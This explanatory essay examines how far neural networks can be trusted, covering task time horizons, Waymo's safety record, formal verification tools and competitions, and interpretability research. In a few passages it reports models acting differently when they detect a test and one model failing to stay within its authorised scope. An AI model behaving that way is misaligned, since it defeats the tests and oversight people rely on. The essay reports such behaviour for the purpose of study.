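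METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. When METR first measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, but the 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes. METR fits a smooth curve to a model's successes and failures. If the curve through these two points continued to 99 per cent, the 99 per cent horizon would be about seven seconds. That is a long extrapolation, and defective tasks could distort it, but it suggests that the tasks a model can complete dependably are much shorter than those it can complete some of the time.

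Dependability has improved as well. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling about every four months. By then METR had put the 50 per cent horizon of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and considered its own tasks too short to measure longer horizons reliably. But even an 80 per cent success rate falls far short of the targets for trains and aircraft. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so their results may not represent ordinary use even if the tasks do.

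Tests can still give good grounds for holding a system back. As Dijkstra said, they can show the presence of bugs, and a few serious failures may be reason enough. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In the company's internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI could make this decision without an accurate failure rate, which it would have needed to claim that the model was safe.

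### Waymo's record

Self-driving taxis provide the best evidence that a record can be enough. Waymo (2026), a sister company of Google, reported in June that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March. Most of these miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with fewer in Austin and Atlanta. The company counts several kinds of crashes, whoever was at fault, and compares them with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The human crash rates it uses exclude motorways.

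Waymo's cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, and 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone. Waymo puts the 94 per cent reduction at 47 crashes, so human drivers would have had about 50 and Waymo's cars had about three. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, gives 45 instead of 47, which also implies about three, and gives the differences for the other kinds of crash. The approximate numbers in this table follow from those figures.

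| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| Airbag opened | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals account for chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes but not for any uncertainty in the human figures. Waymo shows its own 95 per cent intervals as error bars on its charts. It also reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In its previous update, Waymo reported reductions of 92, 83 and 82 per cent for the three kinds of crash in the table, so the results changed little as the mileage grew.

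This record is large enough to show that the cars do better than human drivers on the streets where they operate, both for injuries overall and for serious and fatal injuries combined. Showing this took far fewer miles than the billions in Kalra and Paddock's examples because injuries are much more common than deaths and the difference between the cars and human drivers is large. But the record is of whole cars, with lidar, maps and brakes as well as networks, and it does not show that a network would be safe without them.

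The analysis comes from Waymo, which sells the rides, and that is a reason for caution. Quartz (2026) reported that the research was peer-reviewed and included work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, and that Waymo must report crashes to federal authorities. Quartz also reported analysts' reservations, including that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped. The record therefore provides little evidence about how safely they would drive on a country road in snow.

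*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025) gave more general reasons to doubt such comparisons. Crash rates for human drivers vary greatly with the circumstances, and companies have an incentive to choose a rate that makes their cars look good. These problems could change Waymo's percentages but are unlikely to reverse the result. Even at the low end of the interval for serious injuries, the human rate used for comparison would have to be more than five times too high to cancel the difference.

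Koopman also objects that any software update could invalidate the earlier record. Waymo's cars now drive over 4 million miles a week. At the rates in the table, they have about three crashes a week that injure someone, and human drivers would have about 16 over the same distance. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the company would probably notice within a week or two. The company would take much longer to notice an update that doubled the risk of death, and some people would have died by then.

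Koopman also argued that overall crash rates can hide particular kinds of bad driving. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. This is illegal because children may be crossing the road, but it doesn't affect crash statistics unless a car hits something. A company could therefore have an excellent crash record while its cars put children at risk.

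Koopman called the RAND study by Kalra and Paddock dated. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, disagreed, saying that its questions and calculations had not aged, and regretted only that it did not cite the two papers from 1993. The size of the study's imagined fleet is outdated, since Waymo's cars drive about nine times as far in a year as those 100 cars would have. But the calculation still shows why nobody can yet draw a firm conclusion about deaths. Human drivers would have had about 2.4 deaths in Waymo's 220 million miles at the average American rate, which is only a rough guide because it includes motorways and country roads. If Waymo's cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would still have had about a 9 per cent chance of driving that far without a death.

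Waymo's record also includes a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not to blame, but a comparison that ignores fault has to count the crash. With one death, the distance needed to show a death rate below the American average rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and with two it rises to almost 580 million. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach 435 million about a year after March 2026. If its cars were only 20 per cent less deadly than human drivers, showing the difference would take more than 50 years.

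## What can be proved about a trained network

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so people can prove theorems about it, as they can about Quicksort. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, which no amount of test driving a self-driving car can do. But a computer may take a very long time to find a proof, and somebody has to decide which property to prove.

### Two units and two cases

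Take a tiny network whose input *x* lies between 0 and 1 and whose output is

*y* = max(0, 2*x* − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2*x*)

Each term is one unit, which outputs zero when the expression inside it is negative. Testing a thousand values of *x* would suggest that *y* never exceeds 1, but would not prove it.

A quick method finds limits for each unit separately. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, 2*x* − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so the first term lies between 0 and 1. The second term does too, so *y* is at most 2. This limit is correct but too weak to answer the question, because the method treats the two terms as independent, when in fact both depend on the same *x* and can never be large together.

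Splitting the problem into cases gives a better bound. If *x* is at least 1/2, the second unit is off and *y* = 2*x* − 1, which is at most 1. If *x* is at most 1/2, the first unit is off and *y* = 1 − 2*x*, which is also at most 1. There are no other cases, so *y* never exceeds 1.

Within each case the network reduces to a linear formula. But *n* switching units have 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible on/off combinations, about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for 300 units. Many combinations never occur (the two units above are never both on), but a verifier has to determine which ones do.

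### Exact search

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that avoids most of this splitting. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property, and at first it allows a unit's output not to match its input. It then fixes the mismatches one by one, and splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only if it has to keep fixing that unit. It has found a counterexample if it reaches a consistent set of values, and has proved the property if every branch is impossible.

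Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case for finding one or ruling one out. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Verifying a network can be hard because a network can encode a logical puzzle. Let the inputs *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "*a* or *b* or not *c*" fails only when *a* and *b* are 0 and *c* is 1. The unit max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*) gives 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. With one such unit for each condition, an input that makes all the units zero solves the puzzle. The network must also rule out inputs between 0 and 1, and *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) can do this because it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore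 solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and people have looked for such a method for half a century without finding one.

A verification method with a bad worst case can still work well on real networks. Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five measurements, such as the distance and direction of an intruding aircraft, and outputs either a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". One property that the system's engineers wrote down, described by Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

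Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that checking one property of one network originally took between a few seconds and several days, and some attempts never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Each counterexample is a combination of measurements for which a network breaks its rule, and random tests could easily have missed it.

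### Bounds first, cases later

Most of the leading tools now start with quick limits like those in the first example, except that the limits still depend on *x*. When *z* is between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is never above the line (*z* + 1)/2. Substituting *z* = 2*x* − 1 shows that the first unit gives at most *x*, and substituting *z* = 1 − 2*x* shows that the second gives at most 1 − *x*. The sum is therefore at most *x* + (1 − *x*) = 1, which proves the property without splitting anything.

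The tools also need a line below each unit, and they can choose its slope, because the line *az* never lies above max(0, *z*) for any *a* between 0 and 1. Suppose a tool has to find an upper limit on *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) for *x* between 0 and 1. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a limit of 1, but a slope of 1/2 gives *x* − (*x* − 1/2) = 1/2, which is the true maximum.

The tool alpha-beta-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, adjusts these slopes step by step, much as training adjusts a network's parameters. If even the best lines give limits too loose to prove the property, it splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases and calculates new limits for each. It continues until it has proved the property on every branch, found a counterexample or run out of time. The method is fast partly because graphics processors can handle many branches at once. For smaller networks the tool also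 uses an exact solver, so the two families of methods overlap in practice.

### Certificates from random noise

Neither approach copes well with very large networks. Randomized smoothing does, but it proves something about a modified system and leaves a small chance of error. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that this label stays the same for every picture within a distance

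*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>B</sub>))

where σ is the strength of the noise, *p*<sub>A</sub> is the lowest plausible probability of the winning label and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the highest plausible probability of any other. The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.975 becomes 1.96. The formula works because moving the original picture a little also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies a little. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote cannot change much.

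Suppose the pedestrian network answers "pedestrian" for all of 1,000 noisy copies. By the 3/*n* rule for testing, *p*<sub>A</sub> is at least 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence. With only two labels, *p*<sub>B</sub> is at most 0.003, and with σ = 0.5 the formula gives *R* ≈ 1.37. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. A typical picture for such networks has 150,528 colour values. An attacker who stays within the distance could change one value from black to full brightness, or change all of them by about 0.0035, which is less than one of the 255 steps that a camera records.

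The certificate holds for the vote, not for a single run of the network, and in this example up to one certificate in 20 could be wrong. Engineers can reduce that risk by using more copies, but every picture already takes 1,000 runs. Strong noise also makes networks less accurate. Still, the method shows that Dijkstra's objection to black boxes has exceptions. The proof relies only on the structure of the noise, which engineers added and understand completely, and not on the structure of the network.

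### What the tools can settle

Eleven teams entered VNN-COMP in 2026, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Alpha-beta-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. A single set of very small networks supplied 1,080 of the problems, and solving all of those raised its overall share. It solved 91 per cent of the rest.

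To settle a problem is also not always to prove the network safe. The table gives alpha-beta-CROWN's results on some of the sets.

| Task | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying pictures with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
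| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying pictures in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying pictures in 200 categories | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty of a problem depends on more than the size of the network. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow a change to only one pixel. The transformers, which have the same kind of structure as language models, are tiny, yet 77 of their problems remained open. In another set, a camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the tool only has to prove that the network still recognises the object.

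These shares are a poor guide to ordinary pictures, because the people who submit problems often remove the easy ones. Konstantin Kaulen's contribution to the competition includes a better measure. He trained six networks with a method designed to make proofs easier, then ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each. One network classified 83.5 per cent of its small pictures correctly. For 66.0 per cent, the tool could also prove that the label would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to two of the 255 steps. In a network trained to withstand changes of eight steps, the two figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Networks with ordinary training classify well over 95 per cent of the same pictures correctly, so networks trained for provable robustness are currently much less accurate.

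### When a verifier is wrong

A machine proof can be trusted only if the verifier is sound, meaning that everything it declares proved is true. Like other programs, verifiers have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools received penalties for wrong answers or for missing or invalid counterexamples. One new tool received 955 penalties, largely because of a bug its developer introduced at the last minute. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94. Alpha-beta-CROWN received one, on a set of problems its developers had designed to expose unsound tools.

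The organisers usually do not know the right answers. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample, and if the counterexample works, the other tool's proof was wrong. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed when nobody finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT received no penalty on that set, but the set's designers had removed most of the pictures for which a standard search could find a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues warn that the set may not reveal unsound tools. ACT made ten errors on other sets, so its 77 additional proofs need confirmation.

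Some problems have known answers. One set contains 100 logical puzzles written as networks, half of them solvable, and four tools got every one right. One of these was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck came second overall and received no penalties. That is a good record, but it is odd to have to trust a verifier because of its record when its purpose is to provide proof. Ladner and colleagues therefore want verifiers eventually to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them, as Isabelle's small core checked the proof of seL4.

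Rounding is another source of error. Most proofs assume that the network's numbers have unlimited precision, but computers commonly keep about seven significant digits. On such a machine, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. Exact arithmetic gives 1, as does the machine if it subtracts before adding. A theorem that the result is always at least 1 would therefore be mathematically correct but wrong about the running program. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that attackers can exploit such differences by searching for pictures that fool a network even though an exact verifier has certified that they can't.

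The competition had to change its rules for the same reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to be within the exact limits and its output to be recalculated with one fixed version of the software. This makes the verdict repeatable, though a different machine might still give a different verdict in borderline cases.

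Rounding is probably the easiest obstacle to overcome. A verifier can round lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that the true value stays between them, and the French tool PyRAT does this on ordinary processors. If a proof shows that the score for "pedestrian" is well above the others, errors in the last digit will not change the label.

### Proofs about language models

The sentence problems in the table come from work on chatbots. One network is meant to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical questions. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. The proof covers only this small network. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and checked whether the network gives the same answer everywhere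 in the box. A counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces, and the box may miss rewordings the researchers did not think of.

Researchers have begun to prove properties of parts of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied its attention heads, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. They certified, for example, that a head keeps giving the most weight to the same word when the numbers representing the text change slightly. They applied the method to versions with 124 million and 355 million parameters, and knew of no earlier end-to-end verification at the smaller size. On the larger version they could certify 41 per cent of cases, and a search for counterexamples showed that at most 91 per cent hold. Each example took about 45 minutes.

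However, the changes they allowed were only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different word. People can change a text only by changing its words or symbols, so no other text lies within that range. The results that span several layers also depend on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, so they are not formal guarantees in the strict sense, although Zhang and colleagues found no counterexample in 450 trials.

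Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that verifiers do not yet scale to a whole language model, so they worked through GPT-2 one layer at a time. They also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's next-word prediction in 21 per cent of cases. Some of those changes may be harmless, but they make it impossible to prove that such a replacement never changes the prediction.

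Another approach is to change the model until a proof becomes possible. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces a mechanism for handling quotation marks, in a model the size of GPT-2, with a short program that people can read, and then proves several properties of it for 1,280 fixed prompts. The paper states that it does not verify GPT-2 in its original form.

Dijkstra's argument that there are too many possible inputs to test them all also applies to statements about all texts. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 pieces of text, so there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible sequences of ten pieces. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try nearly all of them. It recommends limiting proofs to inputs with a known structure, such as sentences that follow a fixed grammar.

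Even GPT-2 is small by current standards. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and 13 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its leading models since. Nobody has proved anything comparable about any of these models as a whole.

### Nobody can write down "pedestrian"

Faster verifiers would not solve the problem of what to prove. For perception, the property is nearly always local robustness, which Cordeiro and colleagues define for a network *f* and one particular input *x*<sub>0</sub>:

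for every *x*, if ‖*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>‖ ≤ ε, then ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*<sub>0</sub>)‖ ≤ δ

Engineers choose two small numbers, ε and δ, and require that if the input moves a distance of no more than ε, the output moves a distance of no more than δ. For a classifier, the usual version requires the label to stay the same.

This statement is precise, but it is far from a specification of "pedestrian", since a network that answers "pedestrian" to every picture satisfies it. It also covers only pictures almost identical to the original. A tenth of a second later, the woman has moved, many pixels have changed by far more than two steps of brightness, and the proof no longer applies.

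Requiring robustness around every possible input would not help, because a network could meet that requirement only by giving every input the same label. Suppose a network never changed its label when a picture changed by less than ε. Engineers could turn a picture of a pedestrian into a picture of an empty street through a long series of changes smaller than ε, and the label would have to remain "pedestrian" throughout. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a more sensible version that allows the label to change where the network's confidence is low. But somebody still has to say where a careful observer would be unsure, which is the original problem.

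Wing's *D* was meant to describe the pictures the network might be given. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition, so verifiers approximate it with small regions around the training pictures.

One way around the difficulty is to use a second network to generate the pictures. In a set of problems from Stony Brook University, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the scenery, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. It is then easy to specify that the estimate must be close to the distance given to the generator. Of the 21 problems, alpha-beta-CROWN proved eight and found counterexamples to twelve. But the proofs hold only for scenes that the generator can produce.

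### Networks that no algorithm can find

Some mathematical results seem to put a deeper limit on what people can guarantee. Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen (2022) studied problems such as reconstructing an image from incomplete measurements. They proved that for some well-behaved problems, an accurate and stable network exists but no training algorithm can reliably find it. In some cases, an algorithm can find a network that is correct to a certain number of digits, but no algorithm can find one that is correct to one more digit with a probability above one half, however much data it has.

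Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, prove related results for classifiers. They assume that inputs are real numbers, which an algorithm receives as increasingly accurate approximations. Suppose the algorithm must answer "yes" if *x* is at least 1/2 and "no" otherwise. If *x* is exactly 1/2, the approximations might be 0.49, 0.501, 0.4999 and so on, and the algorithm can never rule out that *x* is slightly below 1/2. Most classification problems on real numbers have this difficulty at the boundary between two classes. Boche and colleagues also show that no single training algorithm can recover every real-valued network exactly from examples, even when the network itself is computable.

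These theorems do not show that trained networks are untrustworthy. The difficulty with *x* = 1/2 affects a comparison written by a programmer as much as one learned by a network. It also depends on unlimited precision, whereas a camera supplies whole numbers from 0 to 255. Boche and colleagues prove that with rounded inputs and parameters these obstacles disappear or become manageable, and that training becomes possible in principle if an approximate answer is acceptable. They also warn that no algorithm can always determine which rounded values accurately represent the original problem.

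The theorems also describe the worst case. Every training algorithm fails on some problem, but that may not be the problem an engineer needs to solve. The theorems are more about finding a good network than checking a finished one. If a network consists of switching units and ordinary computer numbers, a verifier can always determine in finite time whether a linear property holds, though it may have to examine an impractical number of cases.

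### Small networks with physical inputs

Defenders of verification, such as Albarghouthi, can accept most of these limits and still argue that narrow theorems about small networks are already useful. The best examples are networks whose inputs are physical quantities. An ACAS Xu network receives distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can write "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges for five numbers, without having to define an aircraft.

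Similar proofs are possible for networks that control machines. To show that a network can keep a drone stable, engineers look for a quantity that always falls as the drone moves, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. If they find one, the drone will settle where it should. The competition included 80 problems of this kind, and the two best tools proved 68 and found counterexamples to the other 12. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft supplier, contributed networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last, in the hope of learning how to satisfy certification authorities. Seven tools settled all 62 problems about these networks, 17 of them with counterexamples. Counterexamples are useful too, because each one gives engineers an exact input to investigate before the network goes into service.

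This is a strong reply for parts that fit the description. A small network with a proved limit on its behaviour could even serve as the monitor for a larger one. But the theorems are narrower than they may sound. The drone in the competition is a neural network trained to imitate the physics of a real drone, so the proof applies to the imitation. The ACAS Xu properties concern a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a sequence of them. Some tools, such as CORA from Munich, can follow a controller and a vehicle together over time, for instance to check that a car keeps a safe distance. The proof then assumes that the measured distance to the car in front is correct, and in many cars another network estimates that distance from a camera.

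## Whether explanation would restore trust

When a network is too large to verify, people often ask for an explanation instead. Computational reliabilism does not require one, but Parnas would not trust a device unless somebody knew how it worked. People who call neural networks unexplained may mean that nobody knows why training produces networks that work on new data, what a finished network computes, or why it gave a particular answer. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) likewise separates the opacity of training from the opacity of the trained model. Progress on one of these questions may not help with the others. A complete theory of training, for example, would not explain why a network found a tumour in a particular patient's scan.

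### Why training works

Statisticians have long explained why learning from examples works. If a method can produce only simple rules, it cannot fit most sets of examples, so a good fit is unlikely to be luck. For example, a straight line will not pass close to a hundred points scattered at random, so if it does pass close to a hundred points, it will probably pass close to the next one too.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this explanation does not fit deep learning. They randomly labelled every picture in a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. The labels then had no relation to what the pictures showed, but the networks fitted them anyway.

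| Network | Labels | Correct on training pictures | Correct on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | true | 100% | 85.8% |
| Inception | random | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | true | 100% | 76.1% |
| AlexNet | random | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | true | 100% | 52.4% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | random | 100% | 10.5% |

Networks trained on random labels did no better on new pictures than guessing, which would be right 10 per cent of the time, so they had memorised the labels and learned nothing else. Because the networks can fit even random labels, their good fit to the true labels is no evidence that they found a real pattern. The evidence is that, after training on the true labels, they also did well on new pictures. They did so without the usual precautions against memorising, such as a penalty on large parameters. Adding those precautions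 raised Inception's score on new pictures only from about 86 to 89 per cent.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replied that theory several decades old already covers this. He gives the example of a formula with powers of *x* up to a high order, trained with a penalty that grows with the power. The formula can fit pure noise, but if the data lie on a straight line, training produces that line, because higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. A method that can fit anything can therefore still favor simple answers.

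Wilson also gives a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

*R* ≤ *R*<sub>train</sub> + √((ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

where *R* is the network's error rate on new data, *R*<sub>train</sub> is its error rate on the *n* training examples, and *P* is a weight that somebody gave this network before seeing the data. The weights of all possible networks must add up to no more than 1. One way to assign them is to give more weight to networks that compress into small files. For a network that takes up *C* bits, ln(1/*P*) is then at most *C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C*.

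Suppose a network fits all 50,000 pictures and compresses to 8,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, the theorem limits its error rate on new pictures to about 24 per cent. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels cannot compress nearly as far, because the labels alone contain about 166,000 bits. Its limit is above 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore distinguishes the two cases in the experiment, which the older explanation could not do.

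This is a real explanation, but it does little to justify relying on a network. The lowest upper limit on the error rate that Wilson quotes for these pictures is 16.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A simple test gives a lower one. Inception, with the usual precautions, got about 11 per cent of 10,000 new pictures wrong, so the upper limit is about 11.5 per cent at the same confidence if nobody used those pictures to choose the network. The theorem and the test both assume that future pictures come from the same source as the old ones, so neither limit applies when a car meets snow for the first time.

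The theorem also gives simplicity no special standing, since it holds for any weights fixed in advance, including weights that favour complicated networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the simplicity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it, since a model with a short description in one language may have a long one in another. They argue that many recent explanations of deep learning appeal to such simplicity without showing why it should lead to correct predictions. Wilson's theorem narrows this gap by showing that a network which fits the data and compresses well will probably do well on similar data. It does not explain why real pictures allow such networks or why training finds them, and Wilson says that deep learning is not fully understood.

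The answer may depend partly on the tasks. In 2018 the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche distinguished programs that represent knowledge about the world and reason with it from programs that fit a function to examples. To find a dog wearing a hat, a program that reasons from knowledge would need facts about dogs and hats, while a neural network computes the answer directly from the pixels. Darwiche thought the success of networks had revealed more about the tasks than about the networks. Few researchers had expected that the function needed to recognise objects would be simple enough to represent compactly and estimate from the available data.

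Darwiche also thought that people had lowered their standards. Early researchers in machine translation worked for governments, where a mistake could cause a political crisis, so they measured how far a program fell short of 100 per cent accuracy. Someone reading a foreign web page is pleased with any accuracy well above zero. Machine translation has improved greatly since 2018, and language models now do work that Darwiche would not have expected from fitted functions. But his warning about standards still applies when engineers move a network from a use where mistakes are acceptable, such as sorting holiday photographs, to one where they are not, such as driving.

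Some researchers now want a theory of deep learning that is closer to physics. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call it learning mechanics and think its parts are beginning to appear. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, and laws that predict how the average error falls as networks and data grow. They argue that researchers can record every parameter at every step of training, and that the difficulty is the complexity of the networks. They also admit that theory still plays little part in everyday practice.

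Such a theory would not certify any single model. Simon and colleagues want accurate predictions of averages, not guarantees for the worst case, and compare their aim to the physics of gases, which predicts pressure without following each molecule. Suppose the theory predicted that networks trained in a certain way miss three pedestrians in 1,000, with little variation from one network to the next. Engineers could then estimate the next network's error rate closely before testing it, and might need fewer tests. They still wouldn't know which pedestrians it would miss, and the prediction would fail if conditions on the street differed from the data the theory assumed.

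### What a finished network computes

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network does by examining the numbers inside it. In 2025 a group at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced hidden reasoning steps and rhyme planning in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku (discussed in the commentary *J-Space*, 2026). The group said its method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried.

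Anthropic went further in July 2026 with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As a language model processes text, each layer updates a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. The researchers wanted to use these lists to identify words that the model was in a position to use but had not written. They calculated how a small change to the list at a given layer would alter the model's later output, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gave them a direction for each word in the vocabulary. Changing the list in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" at some point.

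One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model correctly continued with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it was prominent in the middle layers. To find out whether the model was using it, the researchers intervened:

1. They measured how far the list pointed in the "spider" direction and how far in the "ant" direction.
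2. They exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the list unchanged.
3. They let the remaining layers run as usual.

The answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

This is much better evidence than finding the word alone, because a network may contain information that it never uses. The researchers also considered whether the "spider" direction simply contained some "8". If it did, swapping the animals should have worked at the same depth in the network as swapping the answers. It worked in earlier layers, so the model seems to have identified the animal first and then its number of legs. Darwiche's contrast between fitting a function and reasoning is therefore less sharp than it looked, because training can produce a function that contains steps of reasoning.

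The researchers repeated the experiment on 50 questions that each required an unstated step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. They counted an exchange as successful if the answer that matched the replacement became the model's most likely output. This happened in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both of the larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. One likely reason for the failures is that the method only finds concepts whose name is a single item in the model's vocabulary. For example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as two separate words.

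The readable directions account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the lists, but for some kinds of question they affect the answer more than the rest does. In another experiment, with 90 questions, the researchers located each unstated concept by a different method and split it into a readable part and a much larger unreadable part. Exchanging the readable part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the unreadable part. The latter figure fell to 6 per cent when they held the readable part fixed.

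For other tasks, the readable part does very little. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Someone who read only these words would therefore miss much of what controls ordinary writing. The researchers also cannot tell in advance which tasks depend on the readable part. And a list such as "spider, legs, eight" does not show how the model relates the three.

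Still, engineers can use partial readings. During some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared inside the models, which suggests that the models had detected that the test was artificial. When the researchers suppressed these words, some models behaved badly in ways that the test had missed. This helps address the problem that models may behave better when they detect a test. But the absence of suspicious words would prove little, because the method overlooks so many concepts. Most of these results also come from a company studying its own models, although outsiders can access readings for some open models.

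### Why it gave this answer

A patient or a loan applicant usually wants an explanation of one decision. For images, this is most commonly a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. In Undark, Regina Barzilay, an MIT computer scientist who helped build a model that predicts breast cancer, called the black-box problem "a myth", partly because such methods exist. Zachary Lipton replied, in effect, that people look at the pretty pictures and pick the one they hoped to see. A 2018 experiment by Julius Adebayo and colleagues supports him. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, and several popular methods still produced much the same maps. Those maps mostly showed the outlines in the picture and could not have explained what the network had learned.

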